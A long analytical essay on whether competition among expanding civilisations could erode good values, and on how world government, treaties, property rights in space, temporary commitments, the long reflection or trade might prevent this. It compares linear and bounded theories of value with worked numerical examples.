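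Even then, meeting aliens could restart the competition. Hanson expects our descendants to meet other expanding civilisations in roughly a billion years, so he doesn't think "forever" is at stake. Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, guesses that there may be no aliens within reach, because life may be extremely rare. If alien power maximisers exist, a civilisation that had limited its growth to protect its values might lose to them. If defence is easy, though, the civilisation could still keep its values in place wherever it had already settled.

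### Fixed values without a ruler

Hanson points out that values can become fixed in two very different ways. A power with stable values could take over and impose them on everyone, or competition in a stable environment could continue until the fittest values were the most common. Suppose a thousand colonies start with different values and no government. If one set of values spreads best and conditions stop changing, nearly all the colonies may end up with it, and any newcomer with other values would lose. So if no one deliberately locks in values, selection might still determine which ones become fixed.

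Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue more generally that even a small yearly chance of entering a state that society never leaves, such as a permanent tyranny or a competitive equilibrium, adds up. At 0.1% a year, the chance that society has entered such a state is 63% after 1,000 years and 99.995% after 10,000. To stay open that long, a society would have to make such states much less likely, which is already a kind of stability.

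Competition may be less permanent than this suggests. A commenter on *Multilateral Lock-In*, which considers whether rivalry among several powers could itself become locked in, notes that centuries of European wars gave way to the European Union. That is a good reason not to assume that any particular rivalry will last. But Assadi points out that competition can change what people want before it ends. If the survivors of a long contest then choose the future together, they will base their choice on the values that helped them survive.

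### Three ways to keep competition from deciding

Any one of Assadi's three conditions might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defence.

A world government could ban practices that win competitions but that almost nobody wants. Countries might form one gradually by giving more power to international bodies, which now depend mostly on rewards and mild penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is building a bomb, but can't force it to stop. A world government could also arise through conquest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country that already has 15% to around 95%. The government would then have to last, and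 even a million years is only a tiny part of the time in which Earth can still support life.

People can coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishermen at Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences, dividing the water into numbered spots and drawing lots for them. Each boat moved to the next spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places, and the fishermen enforced the rules themselves.

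Rival states find this harder because they can't rely on each other's promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and consider giving it 60% of the disputed land instead of fighting. The weaker country may refuse, because the extra land would enable its rival to demand more next year.

Assadi considers a system in which each country pays a deposit that it loses if it is caught cheating. If a country would gain 10 by cheating and has a 50% chance of getting caught, the deposit must be more than 20 to deter it. Deposits might work for carbon emissions, but no country owns anything valuable enough to serve as a deposit against the theft of a galaxy.

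Rivals could also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement without further orders. But each side would have to trust the shared code. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for nuclear inspections that looked correct but was designed to give false results. The winning program let an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons that it had kept.

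If defence had a strong advantage, groups wouldn't need to agree at all. Assadi notes that they might still have to give up consumption now for benefits in the very distant future, and it isn't clear that people would.

To apply Assadi's lower-bound formula, suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance of no world government. If there is none, there is a 50% chance that coordination is too weak as well. If both are missing, there is a 50% chance that defence has no strong advantage. Then

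P(evolutionary future) ≥ 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

If there is also a 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover happens first, the floor falls to 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12.

Each later probability has to assume the earlier failures. For example, deep mistrust could prevent both a world government and strong treaties, so someone who thinks coordination is likely overall might still think it unlikely in a world that had failed to form a world government. If all three factors have the same probability, it must be 21% or less for the floor to be below 1%. If half of all evolutionary futures would be tolerable, a 15% chance of an evolutionary future means a 7.5% chance of value erosion.

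Assadi measures the tractability of value erosion by how much a reasonable effort could reduce the risk. If diplomacy cut the middle factor from 0.5 to 0.4, the floor would fall from 15% to 12%. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government, because a world government brings a greater risk of tyranny.

### Narrower forms of control

People could restrain competition without agreeing on a full set of values. Bostrom's taxes and subsidies are one of several ways to do this.

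| Measure | What it fixes | What it leaves open | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on power maximisers | Which agents may not arise or grow | Almost all other values | Ordinary agents gradually come to want power for its own sake |
| Property rights in space | Who owns which stars | How owners use them | An unfair first division lasts for billions of years |
| Binding treaties | The terms agreed | Everything else | One side cheats, or machines enforce a mistake |
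| Temporary commitments | Rules for a limited period | Whether to renew them | The rules lapse at a bad moment, or rulers make them permanent |
| Long reflection | A ban on irreversible steps | The final choice of values | The pause never ends, or makes people think less well |

A member of the audience at Carlsmith's talk proposed banning only power maximisers and allowing every other kind of value. Carlsmith agreed that the problem is easier if only a narrow range of values is dangerous, but added that good values may have other competitive disadvantages, such as a refusal to lie or steal. Another questioner noted that the first such agents would be only partly power maximisers, so a ban would also have to deal with agents moving in that direction.

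Officials would have trouble telling who was covered, because a patient altruist who reinvests everything for a million years behaves just like a power maximiser until the day she stops. To tell the two apart, officials would have to inspect their minds. Officials could instead limit everyone's growth, but that would be a much broader form of control.

Assigning property rights to the stars before anyone leaves would remove much of the reason to race to settle them, provided that someone could enforce those rights. But MacAskill warns that if star systems are easy to defend, the first division could last indefinitely. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, most stars would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began. If the stars were auctioned, most would go to the richest bidders. A company with 30% of the world's wealth at the time might own about 30% of the stars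 for billions of years.

Secure ownership also wouldn't stop selection, because patient owners could keep buying stars from owners who spent more. A ban on such sales would prevent this, but it would make the initial division of stars matter even more.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests starting with small legal changes. A new space treaty could bar anyone from travelling beyond the solar system to claim resources without international agreement. Other limits could take effect only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, since the negotiators don't expect rapid settlement soon. Resources within the solar system matter too, because the Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country that captured much of that energy could outgrow all the others without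 fighting them.

**Binding treaties.** MacAskill imagines two countries that each verify that all of the other's military and police AI systems will obey a shared treaty. If either country then tried to break the treaty, its own forces would refuse to help. This could solve the problem of the disputed land, because the stronger country would be unable to take more later. But the systems would enforce a bad treaty just as faithfully. Suppose the treaty protects "persons", defined as biological humans, and a century later most people are emulations. There might then be nobody with the power to correct the definition. A power maximiser would also have little reason to sign unless the others were strong enough to force it to.

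**Temporary commitments.** MacAskill therefore recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and these came into force four years after that. MacAskill suggests that if digital minds could live through centuries in a single year, the time limit could depend on how much computation they had done.

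An expiry date works well for something people can reverse, such as the voting rules of an international body. It is riskier for a ban on interstellar travel, because if the ban lapsed for a month, ships could leave and never be caught. Rulers might also use a temporary grant of power to make their rule permanent, as in MacAskill's example of lock-in escape velocity.

### The long reflection and its paradox

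MacAskill's proposal to reflect for centuries before doing anything irreversible is known as the long reflection. Its supporters would first make humanity safe from extinction, and some have suggested a pause of up to a million years. MacAskill recognises a "lock-in paradox" in this proposal, because people would have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. For example, they might need to protect free speech even from a large majority that wanted to abolish it.

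In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), Hanson argues that the controls would have to be far stricter than supporters expect, because many small choices add up within decades to changes that are too hard to undo. If parents start choosing their children's temperaments, for example, no single birth is a turning point, but after three generations nobody may want to go back. Preventing every change of this kind would take a much more intrusive authority than preventing nuclear war. People who grew up under that authority might see a static world as ideal. If ending the pause on such changes required a strong consensus, a small group could then keep it going forever.

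He accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. Toby Ord, who supports a long reflection, wants only the minimum binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. So they disagree partly about how much such minimal rules could achieve. Rules against nuclear war and engineered plagues might prevent extinction, but they wouldn't stop one group from slowly outgrowing the rest.

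A contributor to the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* says Hanson opposes the long reflection because he isn't trying to make the future good by present human standards. That difference in values may explain why the aim doesn't appeal to him, but it doesn't answer his argument that the pause would change people's values.

Wei Dai's worry that people reason worse without competition also applies to the pause. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* makes the same argument and adds that without growth, people could get richer only at others' expense, and might use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share. The essay mentions Japan's long isolation, which doesn't seem to have produced any great advance, though one country is weak evidence.

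Two parts of MacAskill's plan also conflict, according to the essay. He wants fairly free migration, because where people move gives some evidence of which societies are better, but he also suggests limits on countries' populations. The most attractive countries would probably reach their limits first and have to turn people away, and migration would then stop providing this evidence.

MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that moral truth and the best arguments only weakly influence what people believe. He wants a long reflection so that this influence can guide people before they do anything drastic. But ending wars and competitive races wouldn't be enough to ensure that good arguments persuade people, since flattering or easily remembered ideas would still spread.

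A pause may not be the only way to protect a variety of values. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a 2022 critique on the blog Crooked Timber, faults MacAskill for neglecting institutions that could sustain many sets of values without constant war. For example, a federation might guarantee its members' territory while letting them compete for residents. A member with unpopular customs would lose people but keep its land, so it could survive to try different ones.

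### What to fix early

Delaying space settlement by even a thousand years to think would lose only about a millionth of its value, if Christiano's guess about the effect of delay is right. The greater danger is that someone else acts in the meantime.

Suppose people who tried to fix a full set of values today would have a 60% chance of choosing good ones. If good values are worth 100 and bad ones 0, trying now is worth 60. After a century of learning, their chance might be 80%. But if there is a 30% chance that a tyrant or a race for space takes away the opportunity first and leaves a future worth 0, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 80 = 56. Now suppose a limit on competition cuts this risk to 10%. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 80 = 72. If the limit also adds a 5% risk that its enforcers seize power, waiting is worth 0.85 × 80 = 68, which is still more than acting now. These numbers are invented,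 but they show how a limited constraint could be worth adopting early even when it is too soon to choose a full set of values.

In a century, people might also learn how easy star systems are to defend, whether probes can cross between galaxies in one jump, and whether anyone can reliably check the values of a powerful mind. The answers affect how much control people need. If defence turned out to be very easy, for instance, they might need rules only for unclaimed territory.

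A constraint on competition also requires much less agreement than a full set of values. A Christian, a utilitarian and a painter could all support a ban on racing for the stars, each for different reasons. Later generations could relax a ban that proved too strict, and nearly all the stars would still be there, but they couldn't recall the ships that had left under a ban that was too weak. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for preventing steps that nobody can undo.

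Even a narrow constraint has to last for as long as breaking it would bring an advantage, and an authority strong enough to keep everyone in the solar system could use that strength for other purposes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could start with modest stability and add more as people became surer of what they wanted. This would make starting easier, but there might never be a clear moment when people decided to lock in their values.

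## How much depends on linear value

Bostrom distinguishes two ways power maximisers could outcompete eudaemonic agents. They could gradually take everything those agents own, until the eudaemonic agents die out. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth kept shrinking. Bostrom calls both outcomes disasters. He thinks that even if the eudaemonic agents survived, power maximisers would spread and consume space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

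On almost any view about value, it would be terrible if everyone who lives well died out. It is harder to judge a future in which they survive with a shrinking share of resources. Suppose ten billion people live happily around one star for billions of years while power maximisers take every other star in reach. The ten billion are no worse off than if those stars had stayed empty. Someone who calls this a catastrophe must think that happy lives around the other stars would have added a great deal of value, which people with linear values accept and people with bounded values may deny.

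### When a small share is enough

Suppose an attempt at lock-in has a probability p of giving good values all the resources in reach, and otherwise leaves nothing of value. An open future, in which competition continues, leaves a share k of the resources for good uses. If v(k) is the value of that share, the attempt is better when

p × v(1) > v(k)

On a linear view, v(k) = k, so lock-in is better whenever p is greater than k. The table uses p = 0.3 and adds a concave view and a bounded view. On the bounded view, value reaches half its limit once good uses have about a thousandth of everything.

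| View | v(k) | Lock-in | Open future, k = 5% | Open future, k = one in a million | Lock-in is better if k is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | k | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.000001 | 30% |
| Concave | k^0.25 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.8% |
| Bounded | k / (k + 0.001) | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.04% |

If competition leaves 5% for good uses, only the linear view favours lock-in, but all three views do if it leaves one part in a million. The case for lock-in therefore doesn't depend on linear value if erosion is strong enough, and steady selection would eventually erode that much. If power maximisers kept an advantage of 0.1% a year, a share of 5% would fall to a millionth in about 10,900 years. However, the share might level off long before that, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a race for space would leave.

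The result also depends on how low the bound is. About 10²² stars are within reach, and many people feel that one star system full of happy people would already achieve at least half of what is possible. To match that intuition, the 0.001 in the formula would have to be about 10⁻²². A share of one in a million would then be ten thousand trillion stars, worth almost as much as all of them. On this view, lock-in would be better only if competition shrank Bostrom's share for good lives to less than half the resources of a single star system, which is close to extinction.

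The comparison also depends on whether the 5% is certain or an average. Suppose the open future has a 10% chance of leaving half of everything for good uses and a 90% chance of leaving nothing. The average share is still 5%, so the open future is still worth 0.05 on the linear view. But it is now worth 0.08 on the concave view and 0.10 on the bounded view, and both favour lock-in. If erosion tends to be all or nothing, people whose values aren't linear should mostly ask whether good lives are more likely to survive competition or an attempt at lock-in.

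### What a failed attempt would cost

A failed lock-in might fix mediocre values instead of leaving nothing of value. Suppose it fills the universe with lives that produce 1% as much good from the same resources as the best lives would.

| View | Best values fixed | Mediocre values fixed | Lock-in: 30% best, 70% mediocre | Open future, k = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 1 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
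| Concave | 1 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Bounded | 1 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A mediocre lock-in is nearly worthless on the linear view but quite acceptable on the bounded one. The attempt is therefore much safer for people with concave or bounded values, and the concave view now slightly favours it. People with linear values lose more by choosing badly. Raising the chance of locking in the best values from 30% to 60% would add 0.30 to the value of the attempt on the linear view, but only 0.03 on the bounded view. So linear value makes erosion look worse, but it also gives people more reason to wait until they know which values they should lock in.

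MacAskill and Assadi (2026) describe a similar choice in *Beyond Existential Risk*, in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of causing extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase control over citizens, lowering the value of all future civilisation by 5%. The government would therefore lower the expected value of the future from 99% of its potential to 95%. But if the 5% were a loss of wellbeing, it would reduce value by only about 0.005% under the bounded formula, and the government would be well worth having.

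Locking in the rule of someone who enjoyed cruelty could make the future worse than an empty universe, and harms may add up without limit even if goods do not. Under the bounded formula, very small shares are worth about 1,000 times their size, so one part in a million is worth about 0.001. If misery counts at the same rate without levelling off, a universe full of it has a value of −1,000. A 0.03% chance of that outcome would lower the expected value of lock-in by 0.3, enough to cancel the whole advantage it had when erosion was at its worst.

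Competition could cause misery too. If 0.03% of all resources in an open future went into miserable lives, the loss would again be 0.3. People who think harms have no limit should therefore compare the suffering they expect from a tyrant with the suffering they expect from competitors that don't care about it.

### How narrow is the target?

The comparison so far has assumed that people can recognise good values. In the 2025 Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how precisely the future would have to go right. They measure value with gambles, so a future has a value of 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between extinction and the best future humanity could feasibly reach. They call any future above 0.5 mostly great. A moral view is easygoing if it counts many likely futures as mostly great, even when people try no harder than they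 do today to bring about the best outcome. It is fussy if it counts very few of them as mostly great.

Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it at any time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. They feel strongly drawn to a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they conclude that this intuition is probably mistaken.

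On a linear view, scale alone makes the target narrow. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. People would also have to use the other galaxies well, and the best uses may be far better than nearly all the rest. In a preliminary survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such memories are weak evidence about what future minds could feel. But if the best use of a star produces even 100 times as much value as an ordinary pleasant use, a universe full of ordinary pleasant lives would achieve 1% of the possible value.

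A future could also miss most of its value because of a single mistake. People might give digital minds no rights, or give them so many votes that human concerns disappear. They might fill the galaxies with blissful beings when what matters is friendship and achievement, or the other way round. They might create too few people, or too many with lives barely worth living. People in such a world could be content and never notice the mistake.

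Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. Fewer than one future in a thousand has a value above 0.5.

Lock-in is also less likely to succeed under this model. Suppose someone has to answer five such questions before fixing values, has an 80% chance of getting each right, and loses nearly everything with one mistake. The chance of getting all five right is 33%, close to the 0.3 in the comparison. With ten questions it is 11%, and with a hundred it is about one in five billion. The fussiness that makes erosion so damaging can therefore also make a successful lock-in almost impossible. People in an open future would face these questions too, and those who keep 5% of the resources might use them badly,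 but they would have longer to work out the answers.

Carl Shulman raised a related objection in the discussion under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a 2025 summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse. He argued that if value is very fragile, any improvement will still leave many factors wrong and most of the value missing. Most of the expected value would then come from worlds where wealth, better reasoning and bargaining systematically get things right. In those worlds, the priority would be to prevent disruption, for example by a whimsical permanent dictatorship. MacAskill replied that the objection works if there are a hundred factors but perhaps not if there are five.

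Moorhouse added that people could make the factors more correlated. Suppose two questions each have a 50% chance of a right answer, and a mistake on either ruins everything. If the answers are independent, the chance of success is 25%. If society gets both right or both wrong, depending on whether it reasons well, the chance is 50%, even though neither question has become easier. That is a reason to improve how people make such decisions before locking in any of the answers.

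### Why a bound may not help

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are fussy too, even though a few good star systems might seem enough to satisfy them. The reasons depend on what exactly is bounded.

The limit might apply to the value of the whole universe, including civilisations too far away for us to meet. Suppose value follows the bounded formula from the start of this report, 2R / (1 + R), where R is the number of flourishing galaxies. If there are no flourishing galaxies elsewhere, ten galaxies of human descendants are worth 1.8 times as much as one. If there are already a thousand elsewhere, ten are worth 9.9 times as much as one, because the curve is almost straight at that point. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can see and may be infinite, so this view would be close to linear in practice.

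To avoid this, the limit could apply only to the difference that humanity makes. But such a view can imply that humanity should choose an option that makes the universe worse. Suppose distant aliens have created a total value of either 0 or 10, with equal probability. Humanity can add 1 in either case, making the total 1 or 11. Or it can choose an option that adds 11.1 if the aliens created 0 and subtracts 8.9 if they created 10, making the total 11.1 or 1.1. The second option gives the same odds of slightly higher totals. But if the value of humanity's contribution can't exceed 2, while its harms count in full, the view implies that humanity should choose the first.

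Even people who accept a limit on value have to decide how to combine goods and bads. They could apply the limit to each separately and then subtract. Suppose one star system of flourishing lives reaches half the limit for goods, and one star system of misery reaches half the limit for bads. A civilisation spreads across 10²² star systems, all of them wonderful except two, which are miserable. If each limit is 1, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads −0.67, so the two miserable systems reduce the total value by about two thirds, to 0.33.

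Alternatively, they could subtract the bads from the goods and apply the limit to what remains. The two miserable stars then make no noticeable difference, so the view is easygoing. But if there were a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to balance them, the total would be 0, the same as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would raise it to 0.5, halfway to the best possible future. It seems strange that such a tiny addition to so much misery and happiness could matter so much.

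A commenter on the summary suggested multiplying average welfare by a concave function of population, so that one more happy star would barely change the total. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the problem, and noted that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. But the view still requires leaving out distant aliens, and it makes the value of a new life depend on how many people exist elsewhere. It would also probably favour near-term extinction, because it limits the value of happy populations but not the disvalue of miserable ones. A small chance of a terrible future could then outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

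Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and not very plausible group. Their argument is stronger against the claim that a great future is easy to reach than for lock-in. If someone totals goods and bads separately and then subtracts the bads, she can think a future is great without people with good values owning every galaxy, as long as almost nobody anywhere creates misery. That might call for a single narrow rule, one of the limited forms of control, but the rule would have to hold around every star, including those that power maximisers had settled.

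### The trouble with linear value

Linear value has a serious problem of its own because it can let very small probabilities dominate people's decisions. On a linear view, a one in 10²¹ chance of filling every star system in reach with flourishing lives, with extinction otherwise, is about ten times as good as a guarantee of filling one system. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, uses "fanatical" to describe, roughly, decision theories that allow this. Applied to lock-in, the linear view would favour a nearly hopeless attempt to control everything over a modest future that was almost certain to go well.

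A defender of linear value can accept that a long shot has the highest expected value and still think it wrong to take it. Fin Moorhouse made this point in an online question session, the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*. He also said that centralising power and hoping that its holder chooses well might maximise the chance of a great future but have a lower expected value than the alternatives. He added that a future with a score near zero need not be bleak, since one with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far.

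Most people who think about this will be unsure which view is right, and averaging the views is harder than it sounds. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare an ambitious option with a cautious option that has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia.

| | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Terrible future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

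The ambitious option looks much like an attempt to lock in the best values. Moorhouse and MacAskill give equal weight to three views: value has no limits, value is limited in both directions, and goods are limited but harms are not. If the best future is better than extinction by the same amount on all three views, the cautious option comes out well ahead, and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction.

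But that way of comparing the views oddly gives the unlimited view less influence when more is at stake on it. In the 1920s, astronomers found that the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would have had to cut the unlimited view's influence to less than a billionth of what it was. Another method, which compares the views two at a time, starting from the cases on which they agree, strongly favours the ambitious option. A statistical method that gives each view a similar amount of influence overall makes the two options almost equal. So people who agreed on how likely each moral view was to be right could still disagree about whether to attempt lock-in.

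### Could trade save most of the value?

The comparison also assumes that either good values get everything or competition leaves them a fixed share. In practice, people with different values might divide the resources and then trade. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether this could lead to a mostly great future even if only a minority cared about reaching one.

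They doubt that nearly everyone will come to agree on what is good. People agree today about things like health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values achievement can both support curing malaria, but they would fill a galaxy with very different lives. As technology lets each of them pursue their aim more exactly, their ideal worlds may differ even more.

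People can trade without sharing the same values. Suppose 99% of the world's wealth belongs to people who want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and hardly care about anywhere else. The other 1% belongs to total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible and don't mind where it is. The majority could trade its claims to distant galaxies for something it wants now, such as faster medical progress. Both groups would then get nearly everything they hoped for. The utilitarians' share of the galaxies would rise from 1% to almost 100%, without anyone fixing a single set of values for everyone.

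The trade works because the majority's values are easy to satisfy. If both groups have linear values and want the same galaxies for different purposes, any galaxy one group gains is lost to the other. They might still find a use that suits both. Suppose one group values bliss, the other values wisdom, and beings who are both blissful and wise achieve 80% of what each group wants. Using all the resources for such beings then gives each group 80% of what it wants, while splitting the resources evenly gives each only 50%. But when each group's ideal use of resources is very specific, such a compromise probably achieves little for either. For example, two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

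Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, as a rough guess, that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists might then end up with about 1% of the galaxies, ten times their original share, once everyone with modest wants had sold theirs. On a linear view of value, that would still leave 99% of the value unrealised, even if the altruists are right about what to do with their part.

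Power maximisers would also bid for distant galaxies, and they would have no reason to give them up for little in return. Trade therefore helps less against the agents who cause value erosion than against people who are merely uninterested in the far future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly imagine bargaining before widespread space settlement, when people would trade claims to resources that nobody can yet reach. Those claims are worth something only if others respect them for a very long time. Trade could therefore remove the need to fix one set of values, but it would still need durable property rights or contracts. Moorhouse and MacAskill list an evolutionary future among the things that could prevent a good bargain.

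Concentrating power could also leave the right values without a representative. If one powerful person in a hundred holds those values, a single ruler has a 1% chance of holding them. If a hundred independently chosen people share power equally, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%, and with a thousand it is more than 99.99%. For easily satisfied values, one representative with something to trade may be enough, so spreading power greatly raises the chance of success. For linear values, what matters is the expected share of power held by people with the right values, which is 1% before any trade in every case. People with bounded values therefore have a particularly strong reason to prefer a divided world to a lock-in that puts one group in charge.

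### What threats could do

The technology that makes bargains reliable could make threats reliable too. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that some groups might modify themselves or make binding commitments to produce things that others hate unless the others meet their demands. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating billions of them unless Bob hands over some of his galaxies. If he agrees, he has fewer resources for what he values, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, he would probably have been better off if Alice had never existed.

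In a footnote to the full *Better Futures* series, MacAskill (2025) considers what happens if executed threats take up 1% of all resources and produce the worst possible results. If the other 99% goes to the best possible uses and bads count as much as equal goods, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of its potential. If bads count 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. MacAskill estimates that bads deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. At 10 times, the future would be worth 0.89.

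The result differs for each main type of view. The table gives the conclusions in *Convergence and Compromise* on whether trade would lead to a mostly great future.

| View | If people carry out some threats | If nobody carries out threats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded; subtracts bads before applying the limit; bads don't count for much more than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded; subtracts bads before applying the limit; bads count for much more | Unlikely | Likely |
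| Bounded; limits goods and bads separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worse than extinction | Likely |
| Linear | Unlikely, unless other groups' aims happen to be compatible | Unlikely |

Preventing threats would therefore rescue trade on every bounded view in the table, but not on the linear one. Threats could do damage even if nobody carried them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people without such scruples.

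A legal ban would be hard to write. Courts punish blackmail and threats of violence, but they let Alice refuse to sell Bob something he badly needs, and let Bob say he will be miserable unless Alice helps him. An ingenious group could disguise harmful plans as ordinary preferences and offer to change them for a price. Judges would have to decide whether a colony really wanted to keep billions of animals in cages or had acquired that wish because others would pay to stop it.

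The ban would also need enforcement wherever someone could carry out a threat. If goods and bads have separate limits, a few star systems of deliberate misery could spoil an otherwise wonderful universe, so a treaty covering 99.9% of the stars would not be enough. People with these values could leave nearly everything else to competition and trade, but they would need at least one rule that applied to every settler.
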